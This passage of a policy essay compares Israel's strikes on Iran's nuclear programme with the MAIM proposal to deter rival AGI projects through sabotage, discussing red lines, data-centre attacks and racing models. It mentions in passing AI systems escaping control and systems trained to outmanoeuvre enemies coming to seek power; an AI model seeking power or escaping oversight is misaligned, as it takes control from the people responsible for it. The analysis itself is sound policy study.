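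The fighting over Hormuz added another argument against Iran building a bomb. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said the strait mattered more than "dozens of atomic bombs". If Iran's leaders believe they can deter attacks by threatening the world's oil supply, a nuclear weapon is worth less to them. But the American blockade makes the strait a less reassuring substitute for a bomb, because it cuts off Iran's own income in the same waters.

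Zimmt concludes that Tehran had not settled the debate by August, and warns that some of the public doubts may be meant to cover a secret effort. Zamirirad (2026) sees a change already under way in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, a study published in October by SWP, a research institute in Berlin. The study describes a shift from "calculated latency", in which Iran let others see how quickly it could build a bomb, to "calculated ambiguity", in which it keeps them guessing about what it has. The Iranian newspaper *Shargh*, which Zimmt quotes, warned against this course because Saddam's ambiguity about his weapons had helped bring on the American invasion of 2003.

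Iranian officials still deny seeking nuclear weapons and say the programme is entirely peaceful, but they have started to attach conditions. On 31 October Rezaei, by then Iran's security chief, said Iran had made no new decision on its nuclear doctrine but that there was debate about keeping it if war broke out again, according to a post on X relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iran's Security Chief Says Nuclear Doctrine Is Open for Debate* (2026). Earlier that month Iranian media quoted a parliamentary spokesman, Hassan Ghashghavi, on growing support for a change. The Levant Files' *Iran's Nuclear Red Line Under Pressure* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified his wording.

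In an opinion piece, *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, Isfahani (2026) goes much further and says Iran is "racing toward" a bomb. His main evidence is about missiles. In March Iran fired two at the island of Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away and twice the range limit it had set itself, and in October Mojtaba Khamenei's website carried a promise of responses with "no geographical limit". Long-range missiles would make a bomb more useful, but Iran also has reasons to want them with conventional warheads. There is no public evidence that anyone has ordered the building of a nuclear weapon. However, more Iranian officials favour having one than before June 2025, and outsiders are now much less likely to notice if work begins.

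### What the campaign gained

The best argument for the campaign is that it stopped Iran from producing more highly enriched uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by about 32 kilograms in the four weeks before 13 June 2025, from 408.6 to 440.9 kilograms. At that rate it would have grown by roughly another 640 kilograms by early December 2026, enough for about fourteen more weapons. The argument holds only if negotiations would have failed and no hidden plant has been enriching uranium since. Even then, Iran already had enough for ten weapons, and the first few would matter far more than any added later.

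As far as anyone knows, Iran has not built a weapon in the eighteen months since the first attack. Supporters of the attacks can count this as time gained, but Iran had also gone years without building one before June 2025. The damage to its enrichment plants is clearer evidence of delay. Before the attacks, Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium within two weeks. It now has to repair or replace its centrifuge halls first, under constant observation from the air.

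The campaign also made the threat of force more credible. Zimmt writes that Tehran had long thought Israel wanted to attack but lacked the means, while the United States had the means but did not want another war. After June 2025, Tehran could no longer rely on either assumption. He therefore recommends that both governments make clear that a decision to build a bomb would endanger the regime. That threat could work only if Iran's rulers believed they would be safer without a bomb, which is hard to believe after two attacks during negotiations.

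*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that between 2023 and 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Losing Hezbollah's protection in the same period was surely part of the reason. Still, other governments might well conclude from Iran's experience that a half-finished programme is the worst position to be in. They could respond by giving up the idea of a bomb or by hiding the work until the bomb was ready.

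### What it cost

In the terms of the earlier worked example, the attacks raised q, the chance that Israel strikes a programme it has detected. They also lowered p, the chance of detecting one, by driving out the inspectors. Spies and satellites make up for some of that loss, and the June attack showed how deeply Israel had penetrated Iran. But spies and satellites are better at finding buildings than at measuring how much uranium Iran has. If Iran moved a few dozen containers of uranium out of Isfahan, Israel might never know they were gone.

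Another strike would also carry new risks. Azizi reports in *Iran's Emerging "Offensive Doctrine" is Becoming Clearer* that Iranian commanders now speak of an "offensive doctrine", and that an army spokesman called an attack on an American base in Jordan on 17 July a "preemptive operation". If Iran means this, it could attack first when it sees preparations for a strike. Azizi adds that Rezaei has argued NPT membership gave Iran no protection, and that a hardline member of parliament says legislation to leave the treaty is in preparation. Withdrawal would end the inspectors' legal right to return.

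### Dependence on Washington

Netanyahu has much less freedom to act without Washington than Begin had in 1981 or Olmert in 2007. Israel needs American bombs to reach deep into Fordow. An attack on Iran now also brings retaliation against American bases and the Gulf's oil trade, which gives any American president a reason to want control of the decision.

Israel has still acted against American wishes at times. Vatanka (2026) recounts in *Iran’s New Security Doctrine and Its Old Dilemma* that Israel bombed a suburb of Beirut in early June 2026, Iran responded with missiles, and Israel then struck Iran despite public American pressure to stand down. Netanyahu reportedly told Washington of his decision very late. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump to Benjamin Netanyahu* that Trump warned Netanyahu he could be "left alone" against Iran if he escalated.

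By late November Netanyahu was pressing for new strikes, partly against what he said was an Iranian effort to develop chemical weapons. Begin's 1981 pledge also covered such weapons. Trump doubted that the danger was imminent. In an interview on 29 November he told Ravid that he had not approved a strike and that Israel should first settle who was governing it. An American official said that a strike without approval would end Netanyahu's relationship with Trump, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu criticizes Trump's delay in Iran strike decision*.

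Netanyahu was then leading a caretaker government, while Gadi Eisenkot was trying to replace him after the October election. They met on the day of Trump's interview. Ravid's sources said Netanyahu offered to hand over the premiership in a joint government once he had finished "the job" with Iran, but did not say how long that would take. Renewed war would have made it much harder for Eisenkot to form a coalition, so Netanyahu had a personal interest in a strike as well as a strategic argument for one.

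Trump said he would wait until the new year before deciding what to do about Iran. However, the day before the February war he had claimed to be undecided after already giving the order to attack. American forces have been told to be ready to resume major operations at any time. On 4 December Trump warned that strikes could restart if Iran did not accept a lasting agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*. Eisenkot, who had not yet taken office, told Netanyahu that he would oppose any attack by the outgoing cabinet that was not part of a wider American-led operation.

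## Red lines against rival AGI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the leading AI powers would threaten to sabotage one another's most ambitious projects. It was published three months before Israel's first air campaign against Iran. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI work at Meta.

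Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government watching a rival approach superintelligence faces two possible dangers. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might use it to invent weapons that give it dominance, such as a missile defence that cancels out other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the government has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The rival can foresee this and may decide that the project isn't worth attempting. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

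They expect states to escalate in roughly this order:

1. Espionage against AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage that spoils a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They compare this to Stuxnet.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which they consider "likely unnecessary".
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

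They want states to make this order known in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of how states will behave, writing that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing AI powers. They do not call for an attack on any existing project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also treats their argument as a forecast. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to get better at disrupting rival projects by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles. They would also like the powers to build data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

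| | Begin Doctrine | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the threat | Israel alone | Each leading AI power, against the others |
| What triggers it | An enemy developing weapons of mass destruction | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| Main targets | Reactors, enrichment plants, scientists | Training runs, data centres, power supplies |
| Method | Air strikes and sabotage | Sabotage and cyberattacks first, missiles late |
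| Status | Declared in 1981 and carried out since | A proposal |
| How the target can retaliate | With conventional weapons | With nuclear weapons |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, call MAIM pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions both are preventive rather than pre-emptive, because neither an unfinished AI system nor an enrichment plant is an imminent attack. They answer that states would see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, since no promise of peaceful use could reassure them. Milanovic's objection to Israel's legal case in 2025 would still apply, because a state about to gain a decisive weapon has not thereby committed itself to using it.

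### Where to draw the line

Begin never defined "develop", and the term is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government threatening a rival's AGI project could set its red line at an amount of computing power, a dangerous capability or a research method.

| Possible line | What outsiders can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A set amount of computing power | Large buildings, power use, heat | Better algorithms let a smaller site do the same work |
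| A dangerous capability, such as designing biological weapons | Little until somebody tests the model | Developers themselves may find out only after training it |
| Fully automated AI research | Very little without spies or inspectors | Automation is gradual, so no single day marks the crossing |

Hendrycks and colleagues favour drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research and development that runs without people, unlike today's research, in which AI assists. Their example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which its owner then copies 10,000 times. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own, disruption "would clearly be warranted". They agree with critics that "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk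 of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a few experts maintain that AGI has already arrived, so governments could not agree on whether a rival had crossed such a line.

The recursion line is closer to the danger, but a developer could get very near it without crossing it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. A company that automated nearly everything but kept a few people to approve each step would still fall short of "fully autonomous". Iran was in a similar position in June 2025, when it had done most of the enrichment work for a bomb without producing weapons-grade uranium.

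*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found researchers divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some also worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work.

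In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, and that MAIM has no such line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to clarify their lines by talking, and early acts of sabotage to serve as warnings. The cyber example only partly supports their case, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a government could cross a line on automated research without anyone outside knowing.

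No government appears to have announced publicly that it would use force against a rival that reached a particular level of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that where these governments prohibit anything, they usually prohibit uses of AI rather than model capabilities. International campaigners pay more attention to capabilities. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports agreement at its workshops on six subjects, including loss of control and help with building weapons of mass destruction. The usual proposal in that debate is to require developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before they release it, which would bind companies rather than threaten another state.

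The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an unofficial call for force in 2023, when he proposed an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that such plans assume outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

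### What a rival could see, and how long it would have

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a reactor, but it is hard to tell what the machines inside are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Until June 2025 inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and measure its enrichment, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to measure in this way and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about how close it was to the red line.

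Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to supplement spying. They speculate that an AI could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was within agreed limits, which would protect trade secrets better than a human inspector could. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand such access. In Iran, force had the opposite effect, because Tehran cited the danger of further attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. A threat that led to inspections before anyone carried it out would be a better precedent for their argument.

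*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues want both, but a developer that improves its defences against theft will probably also make spying and sabotage harder for rival states, which may not believe that the defences are only meant to stop thieves.

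Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's argument that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if that time proved too short.

Even under the slower projections, a government would have little time for the kind of deliberation that preceded the Osirak raid. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automation might speed up AI research tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. The Israeli cabinet approved the raid almost eight months before it took place, and at that pace AI would advance by more than six years' worth of progress in the same time. A government would therefore have to decide on its response in advance or act on early, uncertain evidence.

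Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the danger is so great, because the United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI and neither may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if one side automated its research first. Both claims could be true at different times, since the gap may stay small for years and then grow quickly. In that case, a threatening government would have the least warning.

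### Copies and smaller sites

An air strike on a reactor destroys something that takes years to replace. An AI training run produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Once a copy exists elsewhere, destroying the original data centre no longer removes the model. An attacker would therefore have to strike before the weights are copied, much as Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor started up. This deadline is firmer than the one at Osirak, because a copied model may be impossible to reach.

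A stolen or hidden copy is of limited use without hardware, though. Running 10,000 AI researchers takes many chips, and a government that lost its largest data centres would have far fewer. An attack could therefore slow a project considerably even if every file survived.

It is less certain how long that would remain true. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any one building. Developers are learning to spread training over several sites, and in time they may not need huge data centres to advance the frontier. The paper concludes that sabotage could slow AI development but probably could not halt it permanently. As efficiency improved, a government threatening attack would also have to worry about smaller amounts of computing power. It would have to watch more and smaller sites,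 and perhaps attack repeatedly, as Israel now has to do in Iran.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that deterrence of this kind is temporary. They hope it would delay the most dangerous projects for some years while governments build a verification system to replace it. Yadlin defended the Osirak raid on similar grounds.

Theft could shorten the delay or make it less necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against the best-equipped state spies, and they put AI companies at level two or three. If China and the United States could each steal the other's best model, neither would fall far behind, so both would have less reason to bomb the other. But theft would also give more people access to a dangerous system.

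Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers could not avoid attack by building underground. They estimate that burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else of value. This argument is strong against putting one enormous computer inside a mountain, but weaker against a project that needs only several medium-sized sites, which is closer to what Iraq did after losing Osirak.

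### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

States have now attacked data centres, though not to enforce a red line on AI. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage at all three. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, although it is less clear that Iran was aiming at the one in Bahrain.

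Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counts at least five data centres attacked by Iran and the United States, including one of Iran's own. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions a reported American or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran in March, which may be the Iranian one in that count.

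Iran said it carried out the July attack because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. It probably also wanted to damage an industry in which the Gulf states and the United States had invested heavily. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, carried a warning that further American aggression could put data centres and AI facilities at risk. That threat was conditional on an attack on Iran, so an American company could not avert it by training a weaker model.

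The attacks give some evidence of what bombing a data centre achieves. The disruption was mostly local at first, because Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere. The physical damage lasted much longer. According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon said in mid-September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had recovered from backups or copies in other regions. An AI developer that kept copies of its weights abroad could similarly expect to lose its machines for many months but keep the model.

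The UAE has reacted much as governments with threatened nuclear plants did. It had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Officials are now likely to spread most of it over several sites, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. If the sources are right, a few months of drone and missile attacks prompted the dispersal and hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues hope governments will agree to avoid.

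### Is it safe to hold back?

A government needs some confidence that obeying a red line will leave it better off. Iran's experience in 2018 and 2025 gave it little reason for such confidence. In an AI race, a government that holds back must also worry that a less cautious rival will cause a catastrophe that harms them both.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two powers are close to deploying AGI, and only the first to deploy it wins a prize worth 100. There is a 20% chance that the system escapes control, in which case each power loses 1,000.

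- A power that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- A power that waits while its rival deploys can expect 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 80. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead, the results would be −1,920 and −2,000. The difference would still be 80 because a catastrophe harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational governments deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Smaller accidents would not end the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

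The result depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy. In the example, a power that was sure its rival would wait could expect zero from waiting and −120 from deploying, so it would wait too. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Restraint therefore depends largely on whether the powers believe they are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that the powers were not racing, and warned that acting as if they were could start a race.

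A threat of sabotage might change what each side expects of the other. If each power has a 50% chance of stopping the other's attempt, and a stopped attempt has no further consequences, the expected results become −60 for going first and −100 for waiting, so a power that expects its rival to try still does better by trying first. It would hold back only if it lost more than 80 from a failed attempt, through wasted investment or further damage. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, a loss of about 9 would be enough.

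Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little extra reason to comply, because it loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged. In the example, this objection is strong when sabotage is unreliable and much weaker when sabotage almost always works.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that even a government determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They add that if it refused all inspections and fortified its project, others would know that its intentions were hostile. That last inference is hasty, because a state may refuse inspections only to protect other secrets, as with nuclear inspections, and a state that has just watched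 others being bombed has good reason to fortify its project.

Neither of Tan's own remedies involves force. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, and the other is to share the prize. In the simplified example, an even split would leave both powers with −160 whichever of them deployed, so going first would bring no advantage. A promise to share would also serve as an assurance, which the most basic form of MAIM lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more limited assurance, that governments allowing inspections could keep running ordinary AI services without fear of attack.

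### An opponent with nuclear weapons

The largest difference between the Begin Doctrine and a red line for AI is that the United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel attacked them. A government that carried out its threat against the other's AI project would be risking its own cities. The United States is surely far less likely to fire missiles at a Chinese data centre, or China at an American one, than Israel is to bomb a hostile neighbour's reactor, and both governments know this.

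Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also be less likely to attack over superintelligence if they dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues point out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. They think governments might take such a risk again if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if its AI systems were plainly improving themselves very quickly.

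Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this danger by relying on the lower steps of their ladder. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, partly because the victim may never be able to rule out a technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since a developer risks losing its project either way. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria gives some support to the idea that deniability limits retaliation, though deniability worked there because Syria also wanted to keep quiet.

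Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects become very resistant to spies and hackers, the only remaining threat will be a missile attack. Important projects will probably get better protection, and they may use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was being trained there, perhaps after its rival had begun to hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the powers agree not to harden their projects against attack. That agreement would have to hold even as companies made the ordinary security improvements they need to keep out criminals.

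Deterrence also requires the other side to understand the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. A government that sees its project as ordinary industrial policy will not expect an attack and may treat sabotage as unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials recognise the stakes, and they compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

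The best argument for MAIM is that an open race may be worse. Governments would have the same fears about a rival's breakthrough, with no agreed limits and less time to make the systems safe. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any such race would create. They suggest, for example, that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work.

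Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. They regard deterrence as a possible alternative to racing and think it could give researchers time to learn to control advanced AI. Deterrence could also make AI harder to control if governments trained their systems to outmanoeuvre powerful enemies, since that would encourage the systems to seek power. They could not determine whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause nuclear escalation, and they put more hope in enforceable international agreements.
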